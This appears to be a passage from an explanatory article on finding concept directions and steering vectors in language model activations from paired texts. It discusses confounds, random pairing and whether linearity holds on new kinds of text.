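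These checks cover only concepts that someone has thought of. A "sentiment" direction may include anything else that changes with sentiment in every pair, just as the formality vector also contained prompt length, and pairs written to separate sentiment from topic will not reveal it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept this limit. In their view, data can identify a concept only relative to the variations that someone has observed, just as two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look identical until someone brings a magnet. Writing pairs that isolate a concept also requires knowing the concept beforehand, whereas the method was appealing because it did not require that knowledge.

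Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest pairing texts at random from an existing dataset, which avoids having to write pairs. But two random texts may differ in thousands of ways, and the theorem holds only if the number of varying concepts doesn't exceed the number of activations in the layer. Their tests on real text used benchmarks with ready-made contrasting pairs, so the tests don't show how well random pairing works.

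Linearity is also hard to establish beyond the texts tested. A direction can accurately predict differences between film reviews but fail on legal documents, and a deployed model will receive both. Researchers can measure side effects directly by adding the sentiment vector on new kinds of text and checking whether the topic changes. This tests the intervention that users will carry out, but as with other steering vectors, an unchanged topic would not show that the vector is unique.
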